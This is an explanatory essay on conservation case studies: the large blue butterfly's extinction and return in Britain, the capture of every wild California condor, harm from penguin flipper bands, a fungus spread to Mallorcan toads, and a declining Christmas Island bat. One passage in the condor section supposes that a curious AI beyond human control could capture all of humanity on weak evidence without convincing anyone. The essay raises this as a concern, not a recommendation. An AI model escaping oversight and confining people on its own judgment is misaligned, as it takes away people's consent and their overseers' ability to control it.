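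In the early 1950s the large blue still had about thirty colonies, but by the mid-1960s naturalists knew of only four. Thomas, in *Why Did the Large Blue Become Extinct in Britain?*, attributes about half of all the losses to ploughing, tree planting, building and quarrying. The rest were unexplained, because the sites looked much the same as before. Conservationists set up nine protected areas between 1930 and 1969, but colonies disappeared as fast on reserves as anywhere else. Yong (2009), in *How research saved the Large Blue butterfly*, describes a fence that conservationists put up around one colony to stop collectors. The fence also kept out grazing animals, so the grass grew and the colony soon died out.

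### From thyme to ant nest

The female lays her eggs on the flower buds of wild thyme, or sometimes marjoram, in June or July. The caterpillar hatches after seven to ten days, eats the flowers for about three weeks and then drops to the ground, at only about 2% of its final weight. Red ants of the genus *Myrmica* find it and carry it to their nest because it smells enough like one of their grubs.

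*The biology and ecology of the large blue butterfly Phengaris (Maculinea) arion* (Hayes, 2015) describes how the caterpillar then settles in an outer chamber of the nest and makes trips to the brood chambers to eat the grubs. The caterpillar copies the ants' sounds as well as their smell, which seems to raise its status in the colony. It eats more than 300 grubs, turns into a chrysalis, and crawls out as a butterfly the following summer.

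Any *Myrmica* ant will pick up a large blue caterpillar, but the caterpillar seldom survives in the nest of the wrong species. Each ant species has its own scent. Research on a related butterfly suggests that the caterpillar's scent is simple at first and becomes more like its usual host's once it is inside a nest, so ants of other species detect it. In Britain, about 90% of adult large blues emerge from *Myrmica sabuleti* nests. Other ants can be the main host elsewhere in Europe, and the butterfly lives in Finland, where *M. sabuleti* does not occur.

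### Six summers on Dartmoor

In 1972 the Nature Conservancy, a government agency, asked Thomas, then a PhD student, to find out why the butterfly was vanishing. (He is not the Thomas who studied the great auk's DNA.) He spent each summer with the last colony, on Dartmoor in south-west England. He called this "the nearest insect equivalent to living with the apes" in *Scientists publish the discoveries that saved the large blue butterfly* (2009), a press release from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

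Thomas followed more than 1,300 eggs and compiled life tables, which record how many animals survive each stage of life. Of the 18 factors he and his colleagues examined, only those connected with the ants explained why the population rose or fell. He recalls in *On a wing and a prayer* that he located the ants' nests by leaving trails of cake crumbs across the moor. Caterpillars were five times as likely to reach adulthood with *M. sabuleti* as with the three other red ant species there.

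He then had to explain why *M. sabuleti* was disappearing. It does best when its brood chambers are at about 21°C. If they cool by even one degree, a hardier relative, *M. scabrinodis*, may replace it. An extra centimetre of grass can cool the soil by two or three degrees. On the British sites *M. sabuleti* needed turf shorter than about 1.4 centimetres, although in the south of France, where the sun is stronger, it thrives in grass 30 centimetres tall.

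Rabbits and farm animals had once kept the turf short enough. In the 1950s a viral disease, myxomatosis, killed many of the rabbits, and grazing these poor hillsides became unprofitable for farmers. Thyme can keep growing for years in taller grass, but *M. scabrinodis* replaces *M. sabuleti* there. A warden could therefore see plenty of thyme and red ants on a reserve where the butterfly had almost no chance of surviving. Thomas's team checked the habitat at every known site, old and new, and found only one with enough grazing.

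### The last colony

That one site was on Dartmoor and held the last colony. Conservationists had given the tenant farmer there generous terms to keep the grass short. The butterflies increased every year from 1964 to 1973, but the breeding area was too small for them to survive a run of bad luck.

| Year | Adults | What happened to them or their young |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | About 300 | Too many caterpillars entered each ant nest, and most died |
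| 1974 | About 100 | Droughts in 1975 and 1976 cut the numbers further |
| 1977 | About 16 | Only five or so were female, and at least one never mated |
| 1978 | 5 | Conservationists caged them, and one of the two females mated |
| 1979 | 22 | None mated in captivity |

By 1976 Thomas knew enough to see that the site was too small. Within two years its managers had improved the land around it enough to feed about 700 adults instead of 300. Thomas's experiments suggested that doing the same work before 1973 would have prevented the crash.

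Caging the last butterflies was risky. In 1978 Thomas estimated a less than 50% chance that at least one of the two females would find a mate in the wild. The female that mated in captivity produced 59 caterpillars for the ant nests, about five times as many as a wild female would have. The 22 adults that emerged in 1979 might have bred if conservationists had left them free, but the 16 butterflies left free in 1977 had produced only five adults.

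Thomas tried to save the large blue, unlike some scientists who have studied a species as it vanished without doing much to stop it. He concluded that conservationists could almost certainly have succeeded if they had started the right measures five or more years earlier. They had the money and the will in the 1960s, but most of what they did then was irrelevant or harmful because nobody had yet done the research.

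### How much harm did collectors do?

Yong writes that Thomas's data ruled out collectors as the cause of the butterfly's disappearance. This is right about the main cause, but the life tables cover only one colony in its last years, so they cannot show how many butterflies collectors took from other colonies decades earlier. The failure of the reserves is not conclusive either, since some collectors may have got in. The state of the old sites is better evidence. Most had lost the majority of their ants, so no colony could have lasted there even without collecting.

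Large colonies could probably also spare some butterflies. Most ant nests can feed only one large blue caterpillar, but after the good summer of 1973 as many as forty entered a single nest. Collecting some of the adults that year would mainly have reduced the number of caterpillars that starved. Great auks had no such surplus, because they laid only one egg a year.

Collectors were a greater threat to small colonies. Somebody who caught five butterflies on Dartmoor in 1977 could have taken nearly every female left in Britain. Thomas counts deterring collectors among the measures that did some good, and collectors may well have wiped out a few colonies that were already tiny. But those colonies had shrunk because of ploughing and long grass, and deterring collectors did nothing about either.

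### Testing the explanation

If Thomas was right, short turf would bring back the ant, and large blues from elsewhere would then survive where the British ones had died out. *Resurrection and resilience of the rarest butterflies* recounts that conservationists first had to get over their fear that cows would harm the butterflies. They then cleared scrub and brought in grazing animals. Thomas had found no *M. sabuleti* at one Dartmoor site in 1973 or 1974, but ten years after the clearance the ant occupied most of the thyme grassland there.

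Thomas's team released the first Swedish large blues in Devon in 1983 and brought another group, of 281 caterpillars, to Somerset in 1992. All the large blues now in Britain descend from the Somerset group. They are the same species as the lost British butterflies but a different local form. In the Royal Entomological Society's *Fifty Years’ Research on the Large Blue Butterfly* (2026), Thomas describes the lost Dartmoor butterflies as small, with large black wing markings.

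The team had also used the life tables to build a mathematical model of colony growth. *Successful conservation of a threatened Maculinea butterfly* (Thomas, Simcox and Clarke, 2009) reports that the ants and butterflies at 78 sites recovered much as the model predicted. By 2008 there were 30% more colonies than in the 1950s. *Densities of the endangered Large blue butterfly Phengaris arion vary by 100-fold* (2025) tested the model again at 19 restored sites, some followed for 33 generations. The model predicted that the best sites would hold up to 100 times as many butterflies per square metre as the worst, and the actual ratio was 129. The density of *M. sabuleti* nests best predicted how many butterflies a site held.

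This is unusually good evidence, because biologists can seldom test their explanation of an extinction by undoing the cause. Protection from collectors is unlikely to explain the recovery. The researchers keep many of the sites secret, but the National Trust, a conservation charity, opens one site, Collard Hill, to the public. More than a thousand people visit each summer, and the butterfly population there grew tenfold in the few years after 2009.

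The early results were more mixed than the 2009 paper might suggest. Attempts to bring the butterfly back to the Cotswold Hills in the 1980s and 1990s all failed. The University of Oxford's *Securing the future of the globally threatened Large Blue butterfly* says that in 2006 every British colony but one was still small, isolated and unstable. Oxford had a reason to stress this, since Thomas moved there in 2007 and the document is meant to show what his research achieved afterwards. But the Cotswold failures fit his theory, because the sites were too cool. Conservationists tried again in 2010 on warmer slopes, with butterflies that emerged earlier to match the local thyme, and these colonies survived. The ideal turf height has also risen to about 2.1 centimetres as the climate has warmed.

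### The newest numbers

*Rapid selection for increased dispersal rates by the endangered butterfly*, by Simcox, Meredith and Thomas, reports more than fifty restored sites and 43 cases in which the butterflies reached a new site by themselves. The two largest populations have about 9,000 adults each, roughly ten times as many as the populations in four central European countries.

The latest annual count is much worse. UKBMS's *UK Summary of changes Table 2025*, from the national butterfly monitoring scheme, shows a 79% fall between 2024 and 2025 at the 17 sites with counts. It also shows a 57% fall over ten years, though that trend is not statistically significant. When the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (2026) announced the scheme's results, it said large blue numbers had "soared" and did not mention the fall. The same table shows a rise of 1,866% since 1983, but the first releases were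 that year, so almost any surviving population would show a huge increase.

A 79% fall in a bad year leaves about a fifth of the butterflies, but the difference between good and poor sites is far larger than that. If the turf and the ants are still in good condition, the colonies should be able to recover.

### Who used the knowledge

This case supports Musk's argument more than the earlier ones do, because people who already wanted to protect the large blue kept failing until somebody studied it closely enough. A superintelligence would presumably take less than forty years to notice that the grass mattered. But the Nature Conservancy hired Thomas because it wanted to save the butterfly. His findings, like the reptile descriptions, could also help somebody with other aims. For example, a landowner who wanted to get rid of a colony could do so just by removing his sheep.

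Curiosity gave scientists a reason of their own to bring the large blue back, because they could not fully test the explanation without reintroducing it. But a test needs only a few sites for a few years, whereas charities, landowners and government agencies have kept up the grazing for four decades. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, built two new sites. Some of these groups also want to help other wildlife that benefits from this work. The rare pale heath violet has increased eightyfold on large blue sites, because *Myrmica* ants spread its seeds. Collectors also helped indirectly. Thomas says that the International Union for Conservation of Nature chose the large blue as one of three butterflies to promote worldwide partly because collectors prized it.

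Conservationists are now using the same knowledge in Denmark, where the large blue had more than fifty colonies in the 1920s and has one today. In *Antenna 50 (1) Highlight*, Simcox and Meredith describe surveying that colony in 2025. They put small piles of cake beside the thyme and marjoram and came back an hour later to see which ants had found it. A site can support large blues only if more than 68% of the food plants are within reach of *M. sabuleti*, and most of this one was well above that threshold. They estimated that the colony had about 6,500 butterflies. *Endangered Butterfly Returns After 50 Years* (Saccone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the team released caterpillars at a nearby reserve that had lost the species in the 1970s. Any that survive in the ant nests should emerge as butterflies in the summer of 2027.

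## The California condor, saved by capturing every bird

In the 1980s, American biologists caught every California condor left in the wild to breed them in zoos, and they began releasing birds in 1992. The gamble saved the species, whereas Britain's large blue butterflies died out even after conservationists caged the last of them on Dartmoor. Museums and egg collectors had earlier helped to make the condor rare, so scientific interest contributed to both its decline and its rescue. But every captured bird lost its freedom for years, and some were never released.

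### Skins and eggs

The California condor is a vulture that feeds on dead animals and has a wingspan of about three metres. A pair normally lays one egg every two years, and condors may not start breeding until they are eight or ten years old, so a population recovers very slowly from extra deaths. Condors once ranged across much of North America. By 1900 there were probably fewer than 200 left, most of them living off dead cattle on Californian ranches, according to Alagona's *Biography of a "Feathered Pig"* (2004).

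In *The California Condor, 1966-76*, Wilbur (1978) searched museum and written records to find out what had happened to the rest. He found that collectors had killed 177 condors and taken 71 eggs, and that people had caught another 24 birds for exhibits or as pets. Collectors took at least 111 of the birds and 49 of the eggs between 1881 and 1910. In 1895 a Texas newspaper valued condor eggs at $18,000 a dozen, according to Yankee Barbareno's *Stealing Condor Eggs (1899)* (2013).

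Wilbur found records of only 41 condors that people had shot for no particular reason, and just three firsthand reports of poisoning. These numbers are hard to compare with the collectors' total, because museums keep and label their condors, while people who shot one for fun had no reason to record it. Wilbur also doubted a popular story that gold miners killed hundreds of condors to carry gold dust in the quills. None of the sixteen gold rush journals he read mentioned it.

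His best evidence against the collectors is that condors disappeared from each area around the time collecting there was heaviest. In Oregon and Washington, collectors killed at least eight condors between 1805 and 1835, and other people shot at least three more, out of a local population of perhaps one to three dozen. But collectors go where there are birds and stop when the birds run out, so the timing would look similar if something else had killed most of the condors.

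Wilbur concluded that shooting and collecting together were enough to explain the decline. He wrote before anybody knew how many condors died of lead poisoning, which they get by swallowing bits of bullet in the animals they eat. Alagona thinks lead probably killed hundreds in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but this is a guess because nobody tested the bodies.

Even so, a rough calculation suggests that collecting mattered. The 111 birds killed between 1881 and 1910 average nearly four a year, or about 2% of a population of 200. Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach*, report that a modern flock in Mexico, which is exposed to almost no lead, grows by about 1.7% a year without new releases. If condors bred about as well in the collectors' day, collecting could have cancelled out their natural growth, and the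 shooting and poisoning added to the losses. Taking eggs probably mattered less, because a pair that loses an egg early in the season sometimes lays another.

Naturalists learned little from all this killing about how condors lived. Harris (1941), in *The Annals of Gymnogyps to 1900*, found it remarkable that nobody had organised a proper study of the living bird until it was nearly extinct. The skins became useful much later, when geneticists found no sign in DNA from them that the vanished condors of the north-west had been a separate population. This removed one objection to releasing Californian birds there.

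### Leave them alone, or catch them?

In 1898 William Hornaday, who had shot bison for the Smithsonian, listed the condor as "Becoming Extinct". In 1937 the Berkeley zoologist Joseph Grinnell thought it would die out only if people kept doing nothing. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, paid for Grinnell's student Carl Koford to study the condor, and Koford was the leading expert on the species for the next forty years.

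Koford believed that condors needed large areas of wilderness where nobody would disturb them. The government set up sanctuaries around their nesting sites in 1937 and 1947. Many who agreed with him also valued the condor as a symbol of wild country. The conservationist David Brower wrote that a condor was only 5% bones, blood and feathers and that "the rest is habitat". He compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs", and according to High Country News (2006) he would rather have seen the species die out than breed in captivity.

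Koford's figures suggested that sanctuaries might not be enough. About 45% of the condors he saw at five sites were not yet mature, so the adults must have been raising plenty of young. Since the population was not growing, condors must have been dying about as fast as they bred. A sanctuary protects a nest, but the parents fly long distances to feed and can die on any ranch along the way. Later researchers also found plenty of food, and good nesting sites that no condors were using.

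By 1980 only 20 to 30 condors were left, about half as many as ten years earlier, according to a press release from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1980). The Service and the Audubon Society had just started a joint rescue programme. They wanted to breed some condors in zoos and fit wild ones with radio tags to learn where they went and what was killing them.

According to *Last Chance for the California Condor?*, Mills had just finished an article in favour of trying this when a routine examination by researchers killed a two-month-old chick on 30 June 1980. Two pairs had tried to breed that year, and the other pair's chick, the only other one known, survived. California's wildlife department withdrew permission to handle condors, and researchers did not fit the first radio tags until 1982.

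The chick's death showed that the critics had been right to worry about handling, which has harmed other animals too. But the halt also did harm, because condors kept dying for two more years and nobody could find out why.

### What the tags showed

A radio tag helps biologists find a dead condor before the body decays too much to examine. Between 1982 and 1986, they traced four of sixteen deaths to poison. Three birds had swallowed lead, and the fourth had died of cyanide from a device for killing coyotes, according to Audubon California's *History of Audubon and the Condor*. These four deaths do not prove that poison was the main killer, but they were unrelated, which suggested that the danger was widespread. A sanctuary could not protect condors from poisoned carcasses outside its borders.

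Six of the fifteen wild condors died in the winter of 1984–85, leaving one breeding pair. Five of the six had no working transmitter, so nobody could be sure what killed them.

Noel Snyder, the biologist who led the government's condor research, wanted to catch all the survivors. In September 1985 the Fish and Wildlife Service considered seven plans and rejected this one, because it wanted to keep some wild *guide birds*, experienced condors that could show released ones how to live. It also feared that people would stop protecting the condors' habitat if no condors lived there. In December it decided to catch them all.

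The Audubon Society, which had supported captive breeding since 1977, sued to keep a few birds in the wild, and a federal judge sided with it in February 1986. The Service had given three reasons for its change of plan, including the high level of lead in one female's blood, but the judge found that it had known about all three when it still wanted a wild flock. He also thought the last five birds would be safer than the six that had died, since four had working transmitters and staff could feed them lead-free carcasses. His opinion, published in Environmental Law Reporter as *National Audubon Society v. Hester* (1986), describes each side as "concerned with one thing — the protection of the species".

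The female with lead in her blood belonged to the last breeding pair and had died in January, before the ruling. Audubon California's history says her death made it clear that the only option was to bring the birds in. Yet at the time, the society went on defending its case until June. An appeals court then called the decision to catch the birds "manifestly defensible", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Can Capture Condors to Save Species, Court Holds*, and the society gave up.

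By then only three condors were still free. The last to be caught was a seven-year-old male whom biologists called AC-9, short for Adult Condor 9. He avoided the biologists for months, until they baited him with a stillborn calf on Easter Sunday 1987 and fired a net over him. The whole species now consisted of 27 birds in two zoos.

### Was there an alternative?

The rescuers told their critics that the condor would otherwise have died out, and the figures support them. If two in five wild condors had kept dying every year, each of the last five would have had about a 22% chance of surviving for three years (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so about one would have been left. That death rate comes from one terrible winter and may exaggerate the usual risk. But losing two condors instead of one would have been a disaster for a flock that small, and nobody knew how to keep lead out of their food.

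Capture was also risky because no California condor had ever mated in a zoo, as Sports Illustrated's *Last Chance for the Condor* (1987) pointed out a month before biologists caught AC-9. An Audubon specialist who reluctantly supported the plan called it "an ecological crapshoot". But zoos had bred the related Andean condor, and the biologists already had a good way to get more eggs from each pair.

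Biologists began taking condor eggs partly because of an accident. In 1982 a wild pair lost its egg early in the season and was courting again within two days. Snyder said there was a reasonably good chance that they would lay another, according to a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service press release. From 1983 biologists deliberately took eggs from wild nests, as egg collectors had done eighty years before, but hatched them in incubators and left the parents to lay again.

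### Puppets and power lines

Zoos used the same method with the captive pairs. A pair that would have raised one chick every two years could now produce two or more eggs in one season. Biologists also used DNA to work out how the birds were related and chose mates accordingly. The first chick conceived in captivity hatched in 1988, and by 1992 there were 52 condors, nearly twice as many as in 1987. The population grew by about 14% a year over those five years, compared with 1.7% in the lead-free wild flock in Mexico.

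Condor pairs could not raise all these chicks, so keepers raised some. The keepers stayed out of sight and fed the chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors, because a condor that associates people with food is unlikely to live long in the wild.

In January 1992 biologists released two California condors and two Andean condors in one of the old sanctuaries. The young birds had no wild adults to learn from. By the summer of 1995 five released condors had died, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

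The keepers taught the next chicks to fear people and power lines. Somebody would step into view, and as soon as the chick noticed, other biologists rushed at it and turned it upside down. Michael Wallace, who later led the recovery team, said a good day was one with "condors throwing up all over at the mere sight of a person". Mock power lines in the pens gave mild shocks.

These lessons suggest that the Audubon Society was right about guide birds, although keeping them in the wild might have meant losing the species' last breeders. The Peregrine Fund, the bird charity that now runs the largest breeding programme, raises young condors alongside adult mentors (*Greater California Condor Recovery Effort*, 2026).

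### Still in intensive care

At the end of 2025 there were 607 California condors, 392 of them in the wild, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026). By the middle of 2026 the total had fallen to 596, with 381 in the wild (BenitoLink, 2026). That year a pair made the first condor nest in northern California in more than a century, but it failed. In October the restoration programme there released seven more birds, according to Graham's *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild* (2026).

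The wild flocks do not yet replace their own losses. Twenty-two wild condors died in 2025, and 16 chicks left the nest. The wild population grew only because zoos and other breeders supplied 46 birds. Bakker and colleagues estimate that without such releases the Californian flocks would shrink by 2.9% a year, which would halve them in about 24 years.

Lead poisoning is the main known cause of death among wild condors. It killed at least 161 between 1992 and 2025, half of those for which biologists know the cause. Avian influenza killed 21 condors in Arizona and Utah in 2023, and biologists began vaccinating condors later that year.

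In 2008, California banned hunters from using lead ammunition in the condors' range, and in 2019 it banned lead ammunition for shooting any wildlife in the state. The birds' lead levels still rose. After the second ban, 42% of sampled condors had some degree of lead poisoning, compared with 28% before it, according to National Geographic's *California's endangered condors have a surprising new foe* (2026).

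Bakker and colleagues found that the bans had worked but two other changes had hidden the benefit. People were shooting more wild pigs, apparently often with illegal lead bullets. The condors were also getting wilder, as everybody had hoped, so they flew further from the release sites and ate fewer of the lead-free carcasses staff put out. In the southern Californian flock, visits to these feeding stations fell by 85% over 27 years, and such changes in behaviour explain nearly all of that flock's rise in lead. Bakker and colleagues estimate that an average condor in either flock still eats fewer than ten contaminated meals a year, but even that few can do harm.

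Staff therefore try to trap every condor in California once or twice a year to test its blood, and they send badly poisoned birds to zoos for treatment. Treatment also carries risks. KQED (2026) reports that two condors died during treatment in 2026, and that a wildfire near Big Sur trapped two others in their recovery pen until firefighters escorted staff in to release them.

The condor's recovery also depends on continued funding. The Peregrine Fund has spent $30 million on condors in thirty years and expects the rest of the recovery to cost another $100 million over the next thirty. Its condor budget for 2026 was $1.45 million short. In 2025 a group in central California started raising money from the public after federal cuts put its releases and lead treatment at risk (KCBX, *Central Coast nonprofit launches fundraiser to save condor programs amid federal cuts*, 2025).

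### The species and the birds

People who say that the condor was saved usually mean the species. It is less clear whether the rescue was good for each condor.

Capture was probably good for the condors caught in the 1980s, at least if what matters is staying alive. Lead was a serious danger to them in the wild, and the zoo gave them vets and clean food. But the biologists later released birds that would have been safer in captivity. About 9% of wild condors now die each year. At that rate, half the birds in a group will be dead in a little over seven years, though condors can live for sixty. The biologists took away birds' freedom and later released birds into danger because both steps helped the population, not for the sake of the individual birds.

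The opponents of capture were not really arguing on behalf of individual condors either. Koford wrote that a caged condor was "uninspiring, pitiful, and ugly" to anyone who had seen one soar, which describes how people feel when they look at it. Critics who preferred what Snyder and his wife called "death with dignity" would have left each bird at high risk of poisoning for the sake of what condors stood for.

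A curious AI could preserve humanity the way these biologists preserved the condor, by capturing every individual. It might even have a good reason, if it expected a war or a plague to kill everyone. The biologists had strong evidence that the condor was dying out, but they also had to convince state officials and judges, and they lost in court once before they won. An AI that people could no longer control would not have to convince anybody, and it could act on weaker evidence.

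The biologists intended to release the condors. William Horn, an Interior Department official, promised to return "what we have temporarily taken from nature", according to a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service press release, and the Service's biologists thought this would take at least five years. The first releases came less than five years after AC-9's capture. His keepers held AC-9 for fifteen years because they wanted him for breeding, and released him in May 2002.

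Another male, Topa Topa, has been in captivity since 1967. He turned 60 in 2026, and Monterey County Weekly (2026) calls him the oldest known living condor. One of his sons lives wild at Big Sur, but few wild condors are likely to come close to Topa Topa's age. In KQED's *California condors are still dying despite a lead ammo ban*, Myra Finkelstein, who studies how lead affects condors, described the wild population as "a bunch of teenagers flying around out there".

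## Penguins, toads and a bat harmed by study or delay

The biologists who rescued the California condor knew that handling the birds was dangerous, because a chick had died during an examination in 1980. Harm is harder to stop when nobody notices it. For decades, biologists put metal bands on penguins' flippers without knowing that the bands reduced the birds' chances of surviving and breeding. A breeding programme that was saving a rare Mallorcan toad also infected some of the wild population with a deadly fungus. On Christmas Island, scientists monitored a small bat for fifteen years as it died out, while officials put off the decision to catch the survivors until it was too late.

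### Bands on flippers

To find out how long birds live and how often they breed, biologists have to recognise individual birds year after year. They put rings on most birds' legs, but a penguin's leg joint is the wrong shape for a ring, so since the 1950s they have fastened a metal or plastic band around one flipper instead. A band costs less than a euro, and anyone with binoculars can read its number, so biologists usually need to catch each penguin only once.

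Penguins swim with their flippers, so flipper bands can make swimming harder. Le Maho, Saraux and colleagues (2011), in *An ethical issue in biodiversity science*, trace reports of harm back to the 1970s. Flippers swell when a penguin moults, and a tight band can then cut a centimetre or more into the flesh. Many teams gave up banding in the late 1980s, but others carried on. In 1993, researchers found that Adélie penguins swimming along a water canal used 24% more energy when banded.

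The teams that kept banding thought a penguin would get used to its band within about a year, and some short studies seemed to support them. One followed sixty Magellanic penguins for thirteen months and found no significant effect on their fishing trips. The banded birds' trips were almost 20% longer, but trips varied so much that this could have been chance, and the study was too small to show whether the bands were harmless.

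### Ten years on Possession Island

In 2011, Saraux, Le Bohec and colleagues reported a much longer test in *Reliability of flipper-banded penguins as indicators of climate change*. In 1998 they chose 100 breeding king penguins at random on Possession Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and injected an electronic tag weighing less than a gram under the skin of each bird's leg. They also put a steel flipper band on every second bird. For ten years, antennas recorded the penguins as they walked between the colony and the sea. All the birds had a tag and only half had a band, so any difference between the groups should be due to the band or to chance.

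| | No band | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the colony after ten years | 36% | 20% |
| Survived the first 4.5 years | 62% | 32% |
| Of those, survived the next 5.5 years | 57% | 60% |
| Average arrival date for breeding | 21 November | 7 December |
| Average fishing trip | 11.6 days | 12.7 days |
| Chicks raised in ten years | 80 | 47 |

The arrival dates and trips are for penguins that had not raised a chick the year before, because successful parents always start late the next time. Saraux and colleagues describe survival as 16% lower in banded birds, meaning 16 percentage points. A banded bird was a little over half as likely as an unbanded one to still be there at the end of the study. They also report that banded birds produced 39% fewer chicks.

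The likely explanation is drag. A penguin that swims less efficiently takes longer to find food and store enough fat to breed. It therefore lays later, and its chick needs feeding at the end of summer, when there is less to catch.

The extra deaths all came in the first four and a half years. Saraux and colleagues think that the bands killed the weaker birds first and left the strongest. The survivors don't seem to have got used to their bands, because even after ten years they still arrived late and made longer trips.

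The survival result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. It is based on about eighteen birds surviving in one group and ten in the other, and if bands had no effect, a gap at least that big would still appear about 4% of the time. The researchers also had to count any bird that left the colony as dead. Seabirds that fail to breed are more likely to move, so some of the missing banded penguins may have gone elsewhere. The late arrivals and longer trips are much firmer evidence. Other researchers had also found longer trips and lower survival in banded Adélie penguins.

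The researchers had to harm some penguins to measure the harm that bands do. If the bands caused the whole difference, the experiment killed about eight adults and prevented the birth or survival of about thirty chicks. That is a small loss if the results persuade other teams to stop banding thousands of birds, but the fifty banded penguins did not benefit.

### Wrong answers about the climate

Many biologists band penguins to learn how a warming ocean will affect them. Saraux and colleagues found that banded and unbanded birds respond differently to sea temperature. The bands made the most difference in years with a middling food supply. From 2004 to 2006, food was so plentiful that banded birds could make up for the drag of their bands, and in 2007 it was so scarce that both groups failed to breed.

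This explains how a careful one-year study could miss the harm if it fell in a very good or very bad year. It also means that nobody can correct the old data by a fixed amount. Le Maho and colleagues also point out that between 5% and 22% of aluminium bands fall off, so researchers can count a living bird that has lost its band as dead. They add that most of what biologists know about how penguins move between colonies comes from banded birds, which may move more because they breed badly.

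The error was especially large for young king penguins. Earlier studies of banded chicks had put their survival between 6% and 47%. Saraux, Viblanc and colleagues followed more than 2,500 young birds without bands and found that 68% to 87% came back to the colony (*Effects of Individual Pre-Fledging Traits and Environmental Conditions on Return Patterns*, 2011). Anyone relying on the banded chicks would have thought the species replaced itself far more slowly than it does.

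So even a scientist who cared nothing for penguins had a reason to stop banding them, because the bands made the results wrong. This supports Musk's view, since wanting the truth was reason enough to do less harm. But that reason exists only when the harm distorts what the scientist wants to know. If bands had killed the same share of birds every year, scientists could have corrected their figures and carried on banding. Somebody also has to find the distortion, which took about fifty years in this case.

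### Tags instead of bands

Implanted tags like those on Possession Island are now the main alternative. A tag costs two or three euros, but the antennas and computers for a colony can cost €30,000, and an engineer has to keep them running. The antennas detect tags only within about a metre, so a penguin that moves to another colony is no longer recorded. National Geographic's *Flipper bands impair penguin survival and breeding success* describes another option, software that recognises a penguin by the markings on its front. It works for African penguins, but most species' markings aren't distinctive enough.

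Some programmes were slow to switch from bands to implants. New Zealand's biologists began banding yellow-eyed penguins, an endangered species, in the 1970s, and their database eventually held records of 13,788 banded birds. According to *Quantifying climate change impacts emphasises the importance of managing regional threats*, the government's conservation department introduced implants but kept the bands for a transitional period to keep new data consistent with the old.

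Another study of the same birds, *Evidence for high inter-generational individual quality in yellow-eyed penguins*, accepts that bands might bias the results but argues that they should matter less for a species that feeds close to shore. This is plausible because drag has less time to add up on short trips. But Le Maho and colleagues warn that bands may be worse for small penguins, because the band is larger in proportion to the flipper.

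### A fungus with no name

Zoologists knew the Mallorcan midwife toad only from fossils until around 1980, when they found it alive in Mallorca's mountain gorges. IUCN's *Re-introduction of the Mallorcan midwife toad, Mallorca, Spain* (2008) reports that Jersey Zoo started breeding it in 1985 with eight wild toads and added twelve more in 1987. Other European institutions later joined in. In 2008, 18 of the island's roughly 34 populations came from releases.

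In 1991 one breeding facility took in *Xenopus gilli*, an endangered South African frog, and kept them in the same room as the toads. Twenty-three of the toads then died. Some of the dead animals carried a chytrid fungus, which infects amphibians' skin and has since wiped out frog species around the world. Scientists did not describe this fungus until 1998, so no health check could have found it in the toads that the facility sent to Mallorca in 1991.

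The infection was discovered after somebody found a dead young toad on the island in 2004. Walker, Bosch and colleagues, in *Invasive pathogens threaten species recovery programs*, traced it back through bodies the facility had kept. Three of the five toads preserved from 1991 had the fungus, as did one of two South African frogs. In the wild, they found it in four of 21 populations. Almost every animal they tested in two of those four had it, and one of these two populations had received toads from the facility in 1991.

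They also compared the fungus's DNA and found that five samples from Mallorca were identical to one another and unlike any from mainland Spain or Britain. This suggests that the fungus reached the island only once and came from further away. They could not determine where it originally came from, because related strains occur all over the world. The evidence against the South African frogs is therefore circumstantial but strong, since the frogs arrived just before the deaths and had the same infection.

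Keeping the two species in separate buildings would probably have stopped the disease from spreading, even though nobody could test for it before it was discovered. Quarantine works against unidentified germs, just as keeping visitors at a distance protects gorillas from unknown infections as well as known ones. After 1998, zoos began testing amphibians for the fungus and moving threatened frogs into quarantined rooms.

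The programme still did much more good than harm. It had created more than half of the island's toad populations, and Imperial College London's *Captive breeding introduced infectious disease to Mallorcan amphibians* reported in 2008 that the toads seemed to be doing well in three of the four infected populations. Two of Walker's coauthors, who helped find out what had gone wrong, worked for the Jersey trust that runs the zoo and started the programme.

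### Cleaning the pools

The fungus was harder to remove than to introduce. In 2009 biologists took all the tadpoles out of the infected pools, treated them with an antifungal drug in a laboratory, and drained the pools. The drug worked, but the first tadpoles they put back soon caught the fungus again.

Scientific American's *Wild Toads Saved from Killer Fungal Disease* describes how the team tried again in 2012, draining one set of pools and also cleaning it with an agricultural disinfectant. Tadpoles that went back into the disinfected pools a year later stayed healthy, while those in pools that the team had only drained fell ill. The team suspected that adult toads hiding in the rock had been reinfecting the tadpoles. The disinfectant spray may have reached those hiding places. The team then disinfected the remaining pools.

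Bosch, Sanchez-Tome and Garner (2015), in *Successful elimination of a lethal wildlife infectious disease in nature*, report that four of the five infected pools were still clear two years later. Thumsová, González-Miras and colleagues (2024), in *Chemical disinfection as a simple and reliable method*, call this combination the only successful attempt to eliminate the fungus, and say the treated toads have stayed free of it and increased in number.

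Few other places are as easy to disinfect as Mallorca, which is dry and has small, rocky pools and few other amphibians that could bring the fungus back. Thumsová and colleagues have since tried a simpler method on a related toad in southern Spain. They added a farm fungicide to ten small water tanks and troughs without removing the tadpoles. Two treatments cleared the fungus from eight of the ten, and at least six were still clear one or two years later. The researchers recommend the method only as a last resort, because such chemicals can also harm amphibians.

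The Mallorcan toad remains endangered, but its population is slowly growing. Ara Balears' *The population of the midwife toad is growing slowly* (2026) gives an estimate of 500 to 1,500 adult pairs. Numbers fell temporarily in the heat and drought of 2023, when the Govern de les Illes Balears counted 17,283 tadpoles and found some breeding pools completely dry.

### Fifteen years of counting bats

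The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that weighed about 3.5 grams and lived only on an Australian island of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. It was common in 1984. Surveys in the 1990s showed a marked decline, and between 1994 and 2005 numbers fell by more than 80%. Biologists suspected introduced rats, snakes, centipedes and ants, or perhaps a disease, but never found out what was killing the bats.

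According to Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, the scientists who monitored the bat urged the environment minister in 2006 to catch the remaining bats immediately and keep them safe while research on the threats continued. The government continued monitoring and research instead. Australian Government papers reported that 500 to 1,000 bats were left in early 2007, and possibly fewer than twenty in January 2009, so the population was halving about every four or five months.

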